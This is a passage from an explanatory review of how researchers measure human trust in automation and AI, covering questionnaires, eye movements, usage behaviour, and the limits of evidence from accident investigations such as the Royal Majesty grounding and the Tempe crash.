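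The study was too small to reliably detect the average correlation that Patton found. If the true correlation were 0.15 and each person gave one trust rating, an experiment with 17 people would have about a 9% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 350 people. Repeated ratings help somewhat, but the aviators rated their general trust only once. The study is better evidence against a strong relation, because it would probably have detected a correlation of 0.6 or more.

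Another limitation is that the aviators rated the system after each trial, when they had already decided how much to use it. Their ratings could reflect how the trial had gone, but a designer wants to know whether trust at the start of a task predicts what an operator will do.

### Ratings, behaviour and eye movements

Researchers have measured trust in so many ways that a weak result may be partly due to the choice of measure. A 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, which Patton cites, found more than 30 measures.

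Ratings are the only measure in which people report their attitude directly, but experimenters must interrupt the task to collect them or wait until it is over. The wording also matters. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* compared three questionnaires among 146 people whose first decision about medical care had differed from the AI's. Ratings of trust in AI health advice correlated at 0.35 with following the advice, compared with 0.24 for a broader survey of trust in automated systems and 0.07 for a scale of general readiness to trust. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, but questions about the advice itself seem to predict behaviour better than questions about a person's general outlook.

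A single score may also combine different attitudes. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that trust has two separate components. A pilot could believe that a system works well but doubt that its designers meant it for the job, and an average of the pilot's answers would hide the difference.

Behaviour is easier to record continuously, and it matters directly for safety. But how people use automation also depends on workload, the task and the time available. Ranes and colleagues describe the use of automation as "behavioral trust". If researchers define trust this way, it will always "predict" use, because the two terms mean the same thing. Dekker and Hollnagel objected to this circularity.

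Eye movements may be more closely related to trust than the use of automation is. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But this figure averages only three correlations, from two studies with 41 people in total. When Patton included a study that made people click to see additional information, the average weakened to −0.14. People may also look less because they are busy, and they can look straight at a gauge without noticing a change.

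Ranes and colleagues decided not to use heart rate and similar bodily signals to measure trust because these mainly reflect arousal, which has more to do with stress than with trust.

Combining measures of reported trust, monitoring and use can rule out some explanations of an operator's behaviour. Suppose three operators all leave the automation on. The first reports high trust and seldom looks at it, which is consistent with overtrust. The second also seldom looks at it but reports low trust, so overload is more likely. The third reports low trust and looks at it often, and is probably supervising a system they doubt but have to use.

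### What accident reports can establish

Accident investigators rarely have a rating of the operator's trust from before the accident, so they infer it from behaviour. They also know how events ended. A strange light seems an obvious warning to someone who knows that the ship was 17 miles off course, but an officer on watch sees many lights and does not know which one will matter.

*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how investigators of military aircraft crashes reached the wrong conclusion in this way in 1947. The aircraft could still fly, other pilots flew the same type successfully, and the pilot had the necessary information. The pilot was also the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently, so the investigators blamed pilot error. When Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied how pilots performed in the cockpit, they found systematic reasons why pilots misread instruments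 and operated controls incorrectly.

Accident reports also lack a comparison group. If 90% of ships' officers trust GPS highly, and trust has no effect on groundings, then about 90% of officers whose ships run aground will trust it highly too. To show that overtrust makes groundings more likely, an investigator would need to know how much officers trusted GPS on similar voyages that ended safely. A list of Autopilot crashes has the same problem.

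Testimony fills some of the gaps, but people who testify after an accident know the outcome and may fear blame. When the Royal Majesty's second officer cited the GPS to explain his false report of a buoy, he may have been honestly describing his trust in the equipment or making an excuse.

Evidence from before the accident is better because knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced it. For example, the operator of Metro train 112 told her passengers about an unseen train ahead, which suggests that she believed the automatic system. The operator of train 214 doubted automatic mode before the accident, so his doubts were not a reaction to it.

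Recordings are very good evidence of what people did. The Tempe video shows how long the operator looked down, but not whether she would have watched the road more if she had trusted the car less.
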